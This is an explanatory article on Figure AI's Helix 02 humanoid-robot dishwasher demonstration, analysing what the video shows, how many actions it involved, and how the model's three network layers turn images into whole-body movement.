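# Figure AI's Helix 02 dishwasher demonstration of January 2026

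## What is Helix 02, and why is emptying a dishwasher hard for a humanoid robot?

On 27 January 2026 the Californian robotics company Figure published a roughly four-minute video in which a humanoid robot empties a dishwasher, puts the dishes away around a full-sized kitchen, refills the machine and starts it. Helix 02, a neural-network model that Figure announced with the video, controlled the robot's whole body. In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure wrote that the robot performed 61 consecutive actions without anyone intervening or resetting the robot or the dishes, and that it believed this was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed autonomously.

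### The company, its robots and the model

Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), he is not a roboticist by training but had already co-founded Vettery, a recruitment marketplace, and Archer Aviation, which makes electric air taxis, and he hired engineers for Figure from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple. In September 2025 investors committed more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times that of the previous round according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid robot startup Figure raises $1B+ at $39B valuation* (2025). Figure listed putting humanoids into homes among its uses for the money, so doing kitchen chores is a major part of what it has promised investors.

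Figure 02 appeared in 2024 and was Figure's first robot to do household chores. By the end of September 2026, Figure had retired it and, according to the company's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), had made robots from the fleet jump into molten steel at a Finnish foundry to protect the hardware designs. Only a few remain in storage. Figure 02's successor, Figure 03, came out in October 2025 with a camera in each palm and touch sensors in the fingertips that, according to Figure, detect forces as small as three grams. To suit homes, Figure also made it 9% lighter than its predecessor and covered it in soft textiles over foam.

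Helix is the software that runs on Figure's robots, and its version numbers are separate from theirs. Press reports have confused the two. Tangermann, in *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well*, called the robot in the video Figure 02. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, called the robot itself Helix 02, while The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* identified it as Figure 03. Figure's own caption reads only "A Figure robot". The Decoder is probably right, since Figure describes Helix 02 as taking input from palm cameras and fingertip sensors, which the company introduced with Figure 03.

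An earlier video may explain the mix-up. Red Hot Cyber's *Figure 02, the robot that loads the dishwasher with precision* (2025) reported that in early September 2025 Figure showed a Figure 02 loading a dishwasher under the first version of Helix. The company's post, quoted in Dorn's *Humanoid Robot Autonomously Loads Dishes Into a Dishwasher Without Breaking Anything*, called the robot "F.02". Four months later, Figure released a second dishwasher video with another "02" in its title.

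### Basic concepts

A *policy* is a learned function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Given a camera image of a cup in the rack and the current position of the fingers, the policy outputs a slightly different position for the fingers. It repeats this many times a second. A recorded movement, by contrast, closes the hand on the same spot even after someone has nudged the cup. Figure argues that most of the humanoids that jump and dance in videos replay motions that engineers planned in advance, with limited feedback along the way.

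A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that takes in images and language and outputs robot movements. To follow one of Figure's sample instructions for Helix 02, "Carry the bowls to the counter", the network has to connect the word "bowls" with certain shapes in the image, and those shapes with movements of the body. Developers often start with a model that has learned the first connection from pictures and text on the internet, then use robot data to teach it the second.

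*Teleoperation* is control of a robot by a person at a distance. For example, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset might guide the robot's arms as they lift a plate from the rack. The operator can do this live, in which case the robot has little or no autonomy, or to record training data, from which a policy can learn to lift plates by itself. Figure's statement that its Helix 02 videos are "not teleoperated" concerns only live control.

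*Proprioception* is the robot's sensing of its own joint positions and motion. When a hand is behind a cupboard door, the head cameras can't see it, but sensors in the joints still measure how far the elbow and wrist are bent. *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) presents a humanoid system called HumiAct, whose proprioception consists of 37 numbers for the joint positions and the orientation of the body.

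*Loco-manipulation* is walking and handling objects as one continuous behaviour, such as carrying a stack of bowls from the dishwasher to a cupboard. By contrast, a robot that rolls up to a counter, stops and then picks up a bowl is moving and handling objects in separate steps.

### How walking and handling interfere

Dishes are hard to handle even for a robot that stands still. It has to separate stacked plates and grip wet glasses that slip, and it may have to pass a glass from one hand to the other to turn it the right way. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* estimates that the rack tolerates errors of only about a centimetre. A humanoid has to place dishes that precisely while balancing on two feet.

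A standing robot stays up as long as the point on the floor directly below its centre of mass lies within the area that its feet enclose. Anything it picks up moves that point. If a robot of mass *M* holds a load *m* at a horizontal distance *x* from its own centre of mass, the combined centre moves towards the load by *mx*/(*M* + *m*). For example, if a 60-kilogram robot holds a 3-kilogram stack of plates half a metre in front of its centre of mass, the centre shifts by 1.5/63 of a metre, or 2.4 centimetres. A single light plate shifts it by a few millimetres at most, and The Decoder pointed out that the dishes in Figure's video were plastic. Reaching can shift the centre further, because the arms weigh more than the dishes. If the two arms together weigh 8 kilograms and their mass moves 30 centimetres forward as the robot reaches into the rack, the body's centre of mass moves 4 centimetres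 before the fingers touch anything. The legs and torso must compensate for these shifts, and while the robot walks they must often do so with only one foot on the floor.

Walking also interferes with reaching, because each step moves the shoulders and changes where the hands can reach. A robot that stops ten centimetres short of the dishwasher has to lean to reach the back of the rack, and the lean shifts its balance again. Many walking controllers make such errors likely because they take continuous commands for speed and direction. *STRIDER* (2026) points out that these commands give little direct control over where the feet land, which is a problem when a task needs one particular foothold.

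Footfalls also shake whatever the hands are holding. In *Hold My Beer* (2025), a humanoid holds a bottle of water while stepping, and the impact of its feet makes the water slosh visibly unless the arms compensate. With a controller trained to steady the hands, the robot carried an almost full cup while walking. *SEEC* (2025) similarly reports that a humanoid could carry a plate of snacks without spilling them once its upper body cancelled the jolts from its steps.

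In *WholeBodyVLA*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much handling tasks depend on the legs. They gave a humanoid three jobs: packing a bag into a carton, loading a box onto a cart, and pushing a heavy cart. Each job had two subgoals, and the robot tried each subgoal 25 times. It succeeded in 117 of the 150 attempts with the team's own leg controller, which they had designed for accurate starts, stops and turns. With a conventional controller that follows speed commands, it succeeded in 81. Of the 36 additional failures, 33 came in the second half of a job, which involves most of the walking, squatting and turning. Initial grasps were barely affected, but the robot sidestepped to the carton, squatted and put the bag inside only once in 25 attempts, down from 13.

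### Separate controllers and their handovers

Engineers have usually dealt with this interference by controlling walking and handling separately. One controller makes the robot walk, another moves its arms, and a *state machine* switches between them. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves to the next when some condition is met. A programmer writes the states and conditions by hand. To pick up a plate from the lower rack, the robot might walk until the dishwasher is within arm's length, stop, steady itself until its body stops swaying, reach, grasp the plate, and walk again.

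With this approach, each controller has fewer joints to manage and is easier to train. Each can also learn from existing recordings, which are plentiful for navigation and for work at a table but scarce for humanoids doing both. Jiang and colleagues regard this shortage as the main obstacle to training a single policy for the whole body, because recording such data by teleoperation or motion capture is expensive.

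Handovers between the walking and reaching controllers are slow and brittle. They are slow because the robot must come to rest before its arms can start, and in a kitchen that pause recurs at every shelf and drawer. They are brittle because each controller must start from whatever posture the last one ended in. The walking controller finishes once the robot stands roughly in front of the dishwasher, even if one foot blocks the door or the far plates are out of reach. The reaching controller cannot make the robot take another half-step. It can only stretch, or fail and send the program back to an earlier state if the programmer foresaw the case. Jiang and colleagues describe robots that finish walking in unstable positions, or in positions that make the next part of the task impossible, and errors that accumulate from stage to stage.

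Running the two controllers at the same time removes the pauses, but according to *PILOT* (2026), separate upper-body and lower-body controllers may have conflicting objectives. For example, the arms may need the torso to tip forward over the rack while the legs work to keep it upright. The split makes training simpler but limits coordination between the two halves of the body, according to *ULC* (2025).

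Jiang and colleagues also tested a modular pipeline on their three jobs. It completed 96 of the 150 subgoals (64%), while their own model, which controls arm movements and steps together, completed 117 (78%). Nearly all of the difference came from the box job, in which the robot had to squat, lift the box and turn with it. Their model completed 36 of the 50 subgoals in that job, and the pipeline completed 18. Of the three jobs, this one is also the most similar to unloading a low dishwasher rack. On the other two jobs, the systems were within three subgoals of each other. Joint control did not always do better, because two other VLAs that the team had adapted to command arms and legs together scored 57% and 42%, below the pipeline. A single model for the whole body can outperform a modular pipeline, but it needs suitable training and a good leg controller underneath.

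Controlling movement and manipulation together does not make the problem easy either. *Beyond Decoupled Control*, published ten months after Figure's video, tested HumiAct, which uses one policy for both. In simulation, the robot had to approach an object and then manipulate it. HumiAct got the robot to the right place in 18 of 32 trials and completed the task in 5. GR00T, a widely used humanoid model, completed 2 after training on the same demonstrations.

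### From Helix to Helix 02

The first Helix, which Figure introduced in February 2025, was a VLA that controlled the upper body but not the legs. It set 35 separate movements of the fingers, wrists, torso and head 200 times a second. Figure's *Helix* reports about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour as training data. Figure reported that its robots could then pick up thousands of household objects that had not appeared in training, following conversational commands such as "Pick up the desert item", for which a robot chose a toy cactus. Two robots running the same network also put away groceries together, passing items from one to the other.

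Even this upper-body version faced part of the coupling problem. Figure explained that moving the head and torso changes both what the robot can reach and what it can see, and that the resulting feedback loops have often made robots unstable. By September 2025, the company had taught Helix to load a dishwasher by adding data, without changing the algorithm. The skills it listed all involved the hands: separating stacked plates, turning a glass over between two hands, and recovering after a bad grasp.

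Figure's *Project Go-Big* extended the first Helix to produce navigation commands, learned from video of people, alongside its hand movements. These commands set the body's speed and direction across the floor but not the movement of each leg joint. The model could therefore steer the robot to the dishwasher but could not, for instance, bend a knee to help an arm reach the lower rack.

Helix 02 was Figure's attempt to close that gap. The model commands every joint, including the legs, using input from head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip sensors and proprioception. Figure calls it "a single neural system", but it consists of several networks stacked in three layers that run at different speeds. The design is meant to let the robot walk while carrying things, adjust its balance while reaching, and correct mistakes as they happen, with no programmed stop between activities. Figure offered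 no side-by-side trial of Helix 02 against separate controllers in the same kitchen. The claim that the new design made the run possible, rather than more data or better hardware, therefore rests on Figure's reasoning and on experiments with other robots.

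## What did the robot do in the four minutes?

Figure published a one-sentence caption for the four-minute dishwasher sequence in its January video, and a short list of the abilities it wanted the video to demonstrate. It published no step-by-step account, so other details come from people who watched the video.

### The order of events

Some of these accounts are stronger evidence than others. Ngo gives the steps in the same order as Figure's caption and in nearly the same words, so that report is hardly independent. Tangermann and The Decoder mention details that Figure's text omits, such as the upper cabinets and the plastic dishes, and had evidently watched the footage. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, describes a Figure robot that moves glasses, bowls and plates between the sink, the dishwasher and the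 cabinets, adds detergent and starts a wash, but it does not identify the video. The description fits the January run better than Figure's earlier demonstrations, since in October 2025 a person still had to start the dishwasher for the robot, according to TIME's *Robots Doing Dishes* (2025). But the description may combine several videos.

| Step | Who describes it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
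| Walks to the dishwasher | Figure, Ngo | Starting point |
| Opens the door | Nobody | The door may already have been open |
| Takes out the clean dishes | Figure, Tangermann | Number of dishes |
| Carries them across the kitchen | Figure, Ngo | Distance and number of trips |
| Puts them in cabinets and drawers | Figure (cabinets), Tangermann (both) | Which dishes went where |
| Closes a drawer with its hip | Figure, Tangermann, The Decoder | Exact point in the run |
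| Loads used dishes | Figure, Tangermann | Whether they came from the sink |
| Adds detergent | Rivière and Denain | Whether this happened in the January run |
| Lifts the dishwasher door with its foot | Figure, Tangermann, The Decoder | Exact point in the run, and whether a hand finished closing it |
| Starts the machine | Figure, Ngo | How it operated the controls |

Figure's caption mentions the walk and the unloading but not opening the dishwasher. One of the company's sample instructions for Helix 02 is "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", so opening the door was probably part of the model's task. This step is not trivial for a humanoid, because the door swings down into the space where a person would naturally stand to pull it. The robot has to pull the door and make room for it at the same time.

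The last steps could also have come in a different order. Many dishwashers have their controls on the top edge of the door, where the user can reach them only while the door is open. On such a machine, the robot would press start before shutting the door. The accounts agree that the robot emptied the machine before refilling it and ended by starting it. Because it put away one load and put in another, nobody had to wait for a wash to finish.

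### The hip and the foot

The robot pushed a drawer shut with its hip and raised the dishwasher door with its foot. These two moves drew most of the comment, and The Decoder used one of them in its headline. Figure says the robot made both moves because its hands were full. Otherwise, it would have had to put the dishes down, close the drawer or door by hand, and pick everything up again.

To close a drawer with its hip, the robot has to stand beside it at the right distance and swing its pelvis sideways. The drawer resists gently while it slides, then abruptly when it reaches the end of its travel. The robot's legs have to absorb that force while its arms keep the dishes level. A controller that only holds the pelvis steady over the feet can't use it to push a drawer.

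Balancing is harder during the foot move. A dishwasher door is hinged along its bottom edge and lies roughly flat when open, a little above the floor. To raise it, the robot must get a foot under the outer part of the door and lift, balancing on the other foot while the door's weight presses down on the raised one. Door springs usually carry some of this weight, so the force need not be large. Tangermann calls the movement a kick, which suggests it was quick rather than a slow lift. Neither Tangermann nor The Decoder reports whether the kick alone latched the door.

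It is unclear when the robot kicked the door. If its hands were full, a kick at the very end of the chore makes little sense, because the last dish had just gone into the rack and both hands should have been free. The robot might have raised the door midway, while carrying off the last of the clean dishes, or it might have been holding something at the end. Figure may also have described the two moves loosely. Tangermann saw both moves as influenced by the recorded human movement used in the robot's training, and many people do handle a drawer or door this way when their hands are full.

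### Carrying, passing and recovering

According to Figure, the robot walked while holding "delicate objects" and kept a stable grip through every step. If the dishes were plastic, the video is weak evidence that the robot can handle delicate objects. A plastic cup survives a grip that would crack a thin wine glass, and it also survives a fall. An empty bowl can also tilt a few degrees on the way to the cupboard without harm. The run therefore tested whether the robot could hold on to light objects while walking much more than whether it could keep them still.

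Figure also writes that the robot picked objects up, passed them from one hand to the other, stacked them and put them away, using both arms together. Passing is useful because the hand nearest the rack is often the wrong one for reaching the shelf. It also lets the robot collect several dishes in one arm before setting off. During each pass, both hands briefly hold the same rigid object. If either arm is slightly out of position, the arms pull against each other through the dish, and if the first hand lets go too early, the dish drops. The robot has to time the release by sight and touch.

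Figure lists "implicit error recovery" among the things the video demonstrates. "Implicit" presumably means that no programmer wrote a separate routine for mishaps. When a plate catches on the edge of its slot, the policy corrects for it as it does for any other change in the camera image. The correction may look like just a short hesitation or a second nudge that a viewer would struggle to distinguish from ordinary movement.

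Figure did not point to a moment in the run when the robot recovered from an error, and Ngo, Tangermann and The Decoder do not describe a slip, a drop or a failed grasp. A run in which little went wrong is a good result, but it gives little information about how the robot copes when something does. Four months earlier, during a photo shoot that TIME attended, a Figure 03 let a towel fall out of a washing machine and could not pick it up. At that time the robot could load a dishwasher but needed a person's help if it dropped something. It is unknown whether Helix 02 could have picked up a dropped cup, since apparently none fell.

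### What counts as an action?

Figure counted "61 loco-manipulation actions, ordered correctly", but published neither a list of them nor a rule for where one action ends and the next begins. Ngo writes of 61 separate locomotion and manipulation actions, so a walk across the room could count as one action, but Figure's term could equally mean that each action combines walking with handling.

The number of dishes the robot could have moved in 61 actions depends heavily on what Figure counted as an action. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 11 of the actions went on doors, drawers and the start button. If picking up a dish and putting it down count as one action each, the remaining 50 actions are enough to move 25 dishes. If Figure also counted the walk, the pass between hands and the turn towards the shelf, each dish takes five actions and the same 50 are enough for only 10.

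Figure's later posts do not settle what counts as one action. *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* presents opening a door as a single behaviour but describes four parts: finding the handle, pressing it down, pulling the door while keeping balance, and stepping around as the door swings. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, Figure's next demonstration, followed the dishwasher video by a little over a month. It lists eight kinds of behaviour but gives no total of actions, so it cannot be compared with the dishwasher run by this measure. Helix 02 sets new targets for the robot's joints 200 times a second, so counting each update as an action would give about 48,000 in four minutes.

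Sixty-one actions in four minutes is an average of about 3.9 seconds each. That is roughly the time it takes to lift a plate from a rack and turn away with it, so Figure probably counted something close to what an observer would call a step, rather than every small finger movement. Some actions may have been much shorter or longer than the average, such as one second to press a button or ten to cross the kitchen.

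A few steps in this chore must be "ordered correctly". The door must be open before the robot can reach the rack, the clean dishes must come out before the used ones go in, and starting the machine comes last. Within each stage, the order mostly doesn't matter. For example, the robot can put away either of two plates first. The chain of steps that depend on one another is therefore shorter than 61.

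The chore does pose one real memory problem, however. A half-full rack looks much the same whether the robot is emptying or filling the dishwasher, especially if the used dishes have no food on them, so the robot cannot tell from a single image whether to take the next plate out or leave it in. Some part of the system has to keep track of the chore's stage, which is presumably what Figure means when it writes that the robot "maintains task state" over several minutes.

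The distance the robot walked is also unknown. Figure writes that the same network produced finger movements of a millimetre and movements across the room, a range of four orders of magnitude. Taken literally, that would make the largest movements ten metres long, which is plausible in a large kitchen, but the phrase is more a figure of speech than a measurement.

### Playback speed and cuts

Companies often speed up videos of their robots. Rivière and Denain found that demonstrations of bedroom tidying often ran at up to ten times their real speed. The best evidence that the dishwasher video wasn't sped up is Figure's own wording. Figure says that the task itself, not only the video, was four minutes long and that the behaviour was continuous. If the footage had been sped up, the task would have taken longer than Figure says.

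The four-minute figure may be rounded. If the run took three and a half minutes, the average would fall only slightly, from 3.9 to 3.4 seconds per action.

Rivière and Denain estimate that Figure's robot worked about 40% slower than a person at the dishwasher. A person would need about 171 seconds for the same work if they mean that the robot took 40% more time, or 144 seconds if they mean that it moved at 60% of human speed. Either speed would be fast for a household robot, since most are two to ten times slower than people, according to the survey. The estimate assumes that the footage runs at normal speed, and it may be based partly on other videos.

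Figure says the robot performed a continuous task without resets, which implies that it did everything in one run, although the company could still have switched between cameras. None of the reporters mentions a visible break or describes checking for one. Rivière and Denain praised a different Figure video, an hour of parcel sorting, for being uncut, but didn't say the same of the kitchen video.

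### The kitchen and the dishes

The whole run took place in one kitchen, which Figure describes only as full-sized. A person who reposted the video on Dailymotion wrote that Figure had confirmed filming it in the kitchen of its chief executive, Brett Adcock. This source is weak because the uploader does not quote the confirmation and mistakes Helix 02 for the robot's name. If the claim is true, the kitchen was a real one, not a film set, but Figure's staff could easily have arranged, measured and practised in it. Figure gave no details of how it prepared the room.

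The dishes were plates, bowls and cups or glasses. The Decoder described them as plastic, which is consistent with the "glasses" in Rivière and Denain's survey because people use that word for any tumbler. Nobody has reported an object in the run that was clearly made of glass or china. The material matters because glass and china break more easily, the edges of transparent, reflective glass are hard to find in a camera image, and a stack of china plates weighs several times as much as a plastic one.

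Cutlery was probably absent too. According to Rivière and Denain, the main limitation of Figure's dishwasher demonstrations is that the robot handled only larger items and no forks or knives. Cutlery makes up a good part of an ordinary household's load. The pieces are thin, lie tangled in a basket and need sorting into a drawer, so leaving them out removes some of the most awkward grasps in the chore.

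Tangermann calls the dishes that went into the machine dirty, but no source mentions any food on them, so they may have been clean. Residue would matter because it makes surfaces slippery, hides edges from the cameras and may need scraping off before the dish goes into the rack. It is even less certain that the robot added detergent. Figure's own text does not list that step, and the only evidence for it is a picture in the survey of a Figure robot loading dishes and adding detergent, with no date given for the footage.

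### Four other clips

On the same day, Figure released four short clips of finer handwork, separate from the run. They show a robot unscrewing a bottle cap, picking a single pill out of a medicine organiser, pushing exactly 5 millilitres out of a syringe, and taking small metal parts from a cluttered box. The parts came from BotQ, Figure's own factory. These tasks depend on the cameras in the robot's palms and the touch sensors in its fingertips. The robot's hand often hides the pill from the cameras in its head, and the syringe's plunger resists unevenly, so the robot has to adjust its push by feel. Picking metal parts from a pile is more like taking a fork out of a cutlery basket than anything reported from the kitchen. Figure did not show the robot doing such work in the middle of a long chore, and it gave no success rates for the clips.

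## How does Helix 02 turn camera images into whole-body movement?

Helix 02 uses three layered neural networks to turn camera images into movement. System 2 sets a goal based on the scene and an instruction. System 1 turns the goal into a target for every joint, and System 0 drives the motors so that the joints follow those targets while the robot stays upright. One of Figure's sample instructions, "Carry the bowls to the counter", requires all three networks because the robot has to grasp the bowls, walk with them and put them down.

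### System 2 sets a goal

System 2 takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. In the dishwasher demonstration, it has to find the bowls and the counter. Helix 02 started from a ready-made vision-language model, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later Figure model. System 2 therefore probably learned to find such objects largely from internet data.

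System 2 outputs its goal as a *latent*, a list of numbers that one part of a neural network passes to another. No engineer decides what each number stands for. Training adjusts the numbers until they carry whatever helps the next network produce the right movement. The latent for fetching bowls may therefore differ from the latent for fetching cups in many places, and no single number means "bowl". The latent doesn't include footsteps or a plan for coordinating the arms with the legs, which Figure leaves to the layers below. System 2 outputs a sequence of latents as the task goes on, presumably something like one for reaching into the rack and a later one for walking to the counter.

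Figure has not published how large this network is or how often it updates the goal, but the first Helix gives an idea of how such a layer can work. Its System 2 had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and produced a new latent 7 to 9 times a second. Figure ran it in the background on a dedicated processor. Each new latent overwrote the last one in shared memory, and System 1 used whichever was there, so its goal was always slightly out of date. Figure trained System 1 with the same delay so that it learned to work with such goals.

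When System 2 makes a mistake, the robot carries out the wrong action skillfully. If System 2 mistakes plates for bowls, the robot may pick up the plates neatly and carry them steadily to the counter. The other two layers can't easily correct the error, because Figure doesn't list the instruction among the inputs to either of them.

### System 1 chooses the joint targets

System 1 receives the latent goal and current signals from the head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip sensors and proprioception. It outputs targets for the legs, torso, head, arms, wrists and individual fingers 200 times a second. A target might be a right elbow bent to 85 degrees.

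The network is a *transformer*, the design that most language models use. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens and calculates how strongly each should influence the others. In the first Helix, some tokens came from the camera images, and Figure added System 2's latent to the same sequence. The network could therefore give more weight to the part of the image that showed the bowls when the goal involved bowls. Figure says that System 1 in Helix 02 is still a transformer guided by System 2's latents, but it doesn't explain how the network combines the new touch signals and palm images with the other inputs.

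If the bowls are in the lower rack, System 1 can set targets that bend the knees and tip the torso forward as the hand reaches for them, because those joints are part of the same output as the fingers. Once the hand has a bowl, the leg targets change to produce a stride while the arm targets keep the bowl roughly level. The robot can start walking without waiting for a program to signal that the grasp is finished. System 1 can also follow a bowl that someone nudges during the reach, even if the latent hasn't changed.

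The robot has to judge depth accurately, because a hand that reaches two centimetres too far forward hits the plate behind. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, Figure's early 2025 report on parcel sorting, describes merging the images from two cameras inside System 1 so that the network could judge distance from the difference between the views. Robots with the two-camera version sorted 60% more parcels in the same time than robots with single-camera versions. Helix 02 also has more than one head camera, so it may judge depth in the same way.

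An error in System 1 makes the robot clumsy. For example, the fingers close beside the rim of a bowl, or the robot stops short of the counter and lets go of the bowl over the edge. Small errors are often harmless because the next targets correct them. Later targets can't undo an early release, though, and a bowl that has rolled under the table may be out of view of every camera.

### Palm cameras and touch

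When the robot reaches for a bowl, its hand often blocks its head cameras' view of the bowl. In a cupboard, the door and shelves can hide the whole forearm. The camera in each palm gives System 1 a close view at such moments, and Figure mentions reaching into a cabinet as one of its uses. The palm camera probably helps most just before the fingers close, because the bowl may fill most of the picture once the hand is holding it.

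The fingertip sensors measure how hard the fingers press, which is difficult to judge from an image. Suppose the robot holds a 100-gram plastic bowl by the rim, with a finger on one side and the thumb on the other. Friction on the two sides must support the bowl's weight *mg*, so each side must press with a force of at least *mg*/(2*μ*), where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. For a dry bowl with a *μ* of 0.5, that is about 1 newton. If water lowers *μ* to 0.2, the minimum rises to about 2.5 newtons, although the wet bowl may look much the same on camera.

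The smallest force the sensors detect is about 0.03 newtons, the weight of three grams. If the sensors are nearly as precise while the fingers are already pressing, they can register small changes in either grip. According to Figure, Helix can use them to tell a secure grip from one that is about to slip. The robot could then tighten its fingers before the bowl moves, instead of squeezing every bowl as hard as the wettest one requires.

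Figure does not say how much the dishwasher run depended on the palm cameras or touch sensors. It calls Helix 02 its first demonstration of policies that depend on both, but it explains the need for them only in the separate clips of finer handwork. A Figure 02 had loaded a dishwasher four months earlier without this hardware, so at least the loading is possible without it. The palm cameras may have mattered more for putting dishes into upper cabinets, where the head cameras have a worse view. Repeating the chore with the palm cameras covered would show whether they were needed, but Figure has published no such test.

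A list of a model's inputs is poor evidence of what the model relies on. In *OpenHLM*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed the current joint positions from the input of an openly published vision-language-action model that commands a humanoid's whole body, and its performance on four tasks fell only slightly. When they also made the model output changes in position instead of absolute positions, the robot drifted into postures unlike those in its training data and failed badly. The value of a sensor therefore depends on the rest of the design.

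### System 0 drives the motors

System 0 keeps the robot balanced while moving its joints to the angles that System 1 chooses. The robot could reach every angle and still fall over, because the right angles for a stride depend on how the body is already moving and whether a foot has landed a little early. System 0 is a network of 10 million parameters that takes in the state of all the joints and the *base motion*, meaning how the body as a whole is moving and tilting. It must also receive System 1's targets, since it has to follow them. It sends commands 1,000 times a second to the actuators, the motors that move the joints. Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

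As the robot walks to the counter, System 0 might stiffen an ankle or shift the hips slightly away from their targets to stop it tipping towards the bowls. Each adjustment also moves the hands a little, which System 1 has to correct for in its next targets. Figure hasn't said how far System 0 may deviate from a target, or what it does when a target would make the robot fall.

Many robots use a fixed rule to turn a joint target into a turning force, or torque:

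*τ* = *k*<sub>p</sub>(*q*\* − *q*) − *k*<sub>d</sub>*v*

Here *q*\* is the target angle, *q* is the actual angle and *v* is how fast the joint is turning. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it like a damper so that it doesn't overshoot. Engineers call this a PD controller. In Hu and colleagues' robot, the balance network outputs adjusted joint positions and a PD controller converts them to torques. Figure describes Helix 02 as running "from pixels to torque", but does not say whether System 0 calculates torques itself or passes positions to a similar controller.

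System 0 receives no camera images, so it can't detect that the open dishwasher door is in the way of the robot's next step. System 1 has to choose leg targets that avoid the door. If the foot hits it anyway, System 0 can react only after the impact has disturbed the joints or the body. System 0's errors are the most dangerous of the three systems' because a badly timed ankle correction can make the robot fall and drop the bowls in under a second, while a wrong goal may waste a trip across the kitchen.

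### Why the layers run at different speeds

Each layer has to respond to events on a different timescale. The goal of carrying bowls to the counter stays the same for many seconds, but a moving hand needs more frequent correction. The first Helix's System 2 updated roughly eight times a second. At that rate, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 6 centimetres between updates, several times the error of about a centimetre that a dishwasher rack tolerates. At 200 updates a second, the hand travels 2.5 millimetres.

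The robot balances roughly like a pole standing on its end. A small lean grows over time *t* roughly in proportion to *e*<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>, where *T* = √(*h*/*g*), *h* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, *T* is about 0.3 seconds. The lean grows by half in an eighth of a second, by less than 2% in 5 milliseconds and by about 0.3% in one. Updating eight times a second would therefore be risky, but 200 times a second would be enough to catch a slow topple. Contact is a stronger reason to update 1,000 times a second, because the force can rise sharply within a few milliseconds when a heel strikes the floor or a full hand bumps a shelf.

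The split is also needed because a network with billions of parameters takes too long to run 1,000 times a second on a robot's own processors, while one with 10 million can finish within a millisecond. Hu and colleagues' model needs about 90 milliseconds per calculation on a desktop graphics card. They tried two shortcuts that would cut this to about 60 milliseconds, but each lowered average progress on the tasks by roughly 20 percentage points, possibly because the movements became jerkier. Speeding up a large network can therefore make it perform worse, which is a reason to leave quick reactions to a separate layer.

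In a 240-second run, System 1 produces about 48,000 sets of joint targets, and System 0 produces about 240,000 sets of actuator commands, five for each set of targets. Figure counted 61 actions, so each action takes an average of nearly 800 sets of targets and more than 3,900 sets of commands.

These totals are for outputs, and System 1 may have done far fewer separate calculations. In the parcel-sorting work, it produced *chunks*, each a short stretch of future movement containing many sets of targets, which the robot carried out at 200 sets a second. If a chunk covered a tenth of a second, ten calculations a second would be enough, or 2,400 in the whole run. The drawback is that the images used to calculate a chunk are older by the time the robot carries out its last targets.

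Figure has not said whether Helix 02 works this way, but its account of two Helix 02 robots tidying a bedroom hints that it might. Figure writes of "thousands of consecutive correct decisions" in two minutes, and of robots updating their predictions tens of times a second. At 200 decisions a second, two minutes would involve 24,000. The wording fits a network that runs tens of times a second and outputs several targets each time, though the wording may be loose.

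The cameras also limit the rate. Figure says Figure 03's cameras have twice the frame rate and a quarter of the delay of its predecessor's, but doesn't give the actual numbers. If they took 60 pictures a second, the robot would use three or four sets of targets for every new image, though each set might still be based on new joint and touch signals.

Chunks also let a robot move faster than the people who taught it. When sorting parcels, Figure's robots could carry out each chunk up to 50% faster than the model had planned. Beyond that, their movements became too imprecise. It is unknown whether Figure sped up the dishwasher run this way, which would be different from speeding up the video.

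### Is it "a single neural system"?

Helix 02 has three neural networks, and Figure trained one of them, System 0, separately and entirely in simulation. Camera images never reach System 0, and System 1 sends its targets to System 0 instead of commanding the motors. Figure's claim that one unified network connects every sensor directly to every actuator is therefore wrong if taken literally. The Decoder similarly reported that a single neural network controls the robot, and then described three tiers.

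Helix 02 divides control into layers by speed, and every layer deals with the whole robot. Older designs instead have one controller for the legs and another for the arms. This difference matters when the robot lifts the dishwasher door with its foot, because the network that sets the leg targets also receives images of the door.

"Neural" is also accurate, going by Figure's description, because learned networks operate at every level and no hand-written program switches between walking and handling. In the first Helix, System 1 and System 2 were close to being one network. Figure trained them together, so errors in the robot's movement led to adjustments in both, and the latent became a code that suited both. Figure has not said whether it trained Helix 02 this way.

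System 0 is easier to separate because joint targets have a physical meaning. An engineer can plot the knee angle that System 1 requested against the one the robot reached. Figure could in principle replace System 0 and keep the layers above, though those layers might need some retraining. *ω-0* (2026) presents a humanoid model that uses a learned code instead of joint targets. Its upper network predicts a chunk of latents for the whole body, and a separate controller turns them into movement.

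### Comparison with published models

Hu and colleagues describe placing a vision-language-action model above a fast body controller as a recent trend in humanoid research. Helix 02 is therefore not unusual in having layers or in commanding the legs and arms together. It adds a middle layer, which lets it set joint targets from images and touch much more often than OpenHLM's 10 times a second.

| | First Helix (2025) | Helix 02 (2026) | OpenHLM (2026) |
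|---|---|---|---|
| Network for scene and language | 7 billion parameters, 7–9 updates a second | Size and rate undisclosed | One model does both jobs, about 10 commands a second |
| Network for movement from images | 80 million parameters, 200 targets a second | Size undisclosed, 200 targets a second | Same model as above |
| Whole-body controller | None described | 10 million parameters, 1,000 commands a second | About 50 targets a second, followed by a PD controller |
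| What the model commands | 35 movements of the upper body | Every joint, number undisclosed | 34 values for the whole body, including two grippers |
| Past images as input | None described | Undisclosed | None described |

OpenHLM can still use a foot as a tool despite its slower rates. In one task, the robot presses the pedal of a rubbish bin and drops in a bottle. It made 85% of the possible progress on average over five attempts. Hu and colleagues also tried separate controllers for the upper and lower body, but these could not do the task because they had no way to command the foot.

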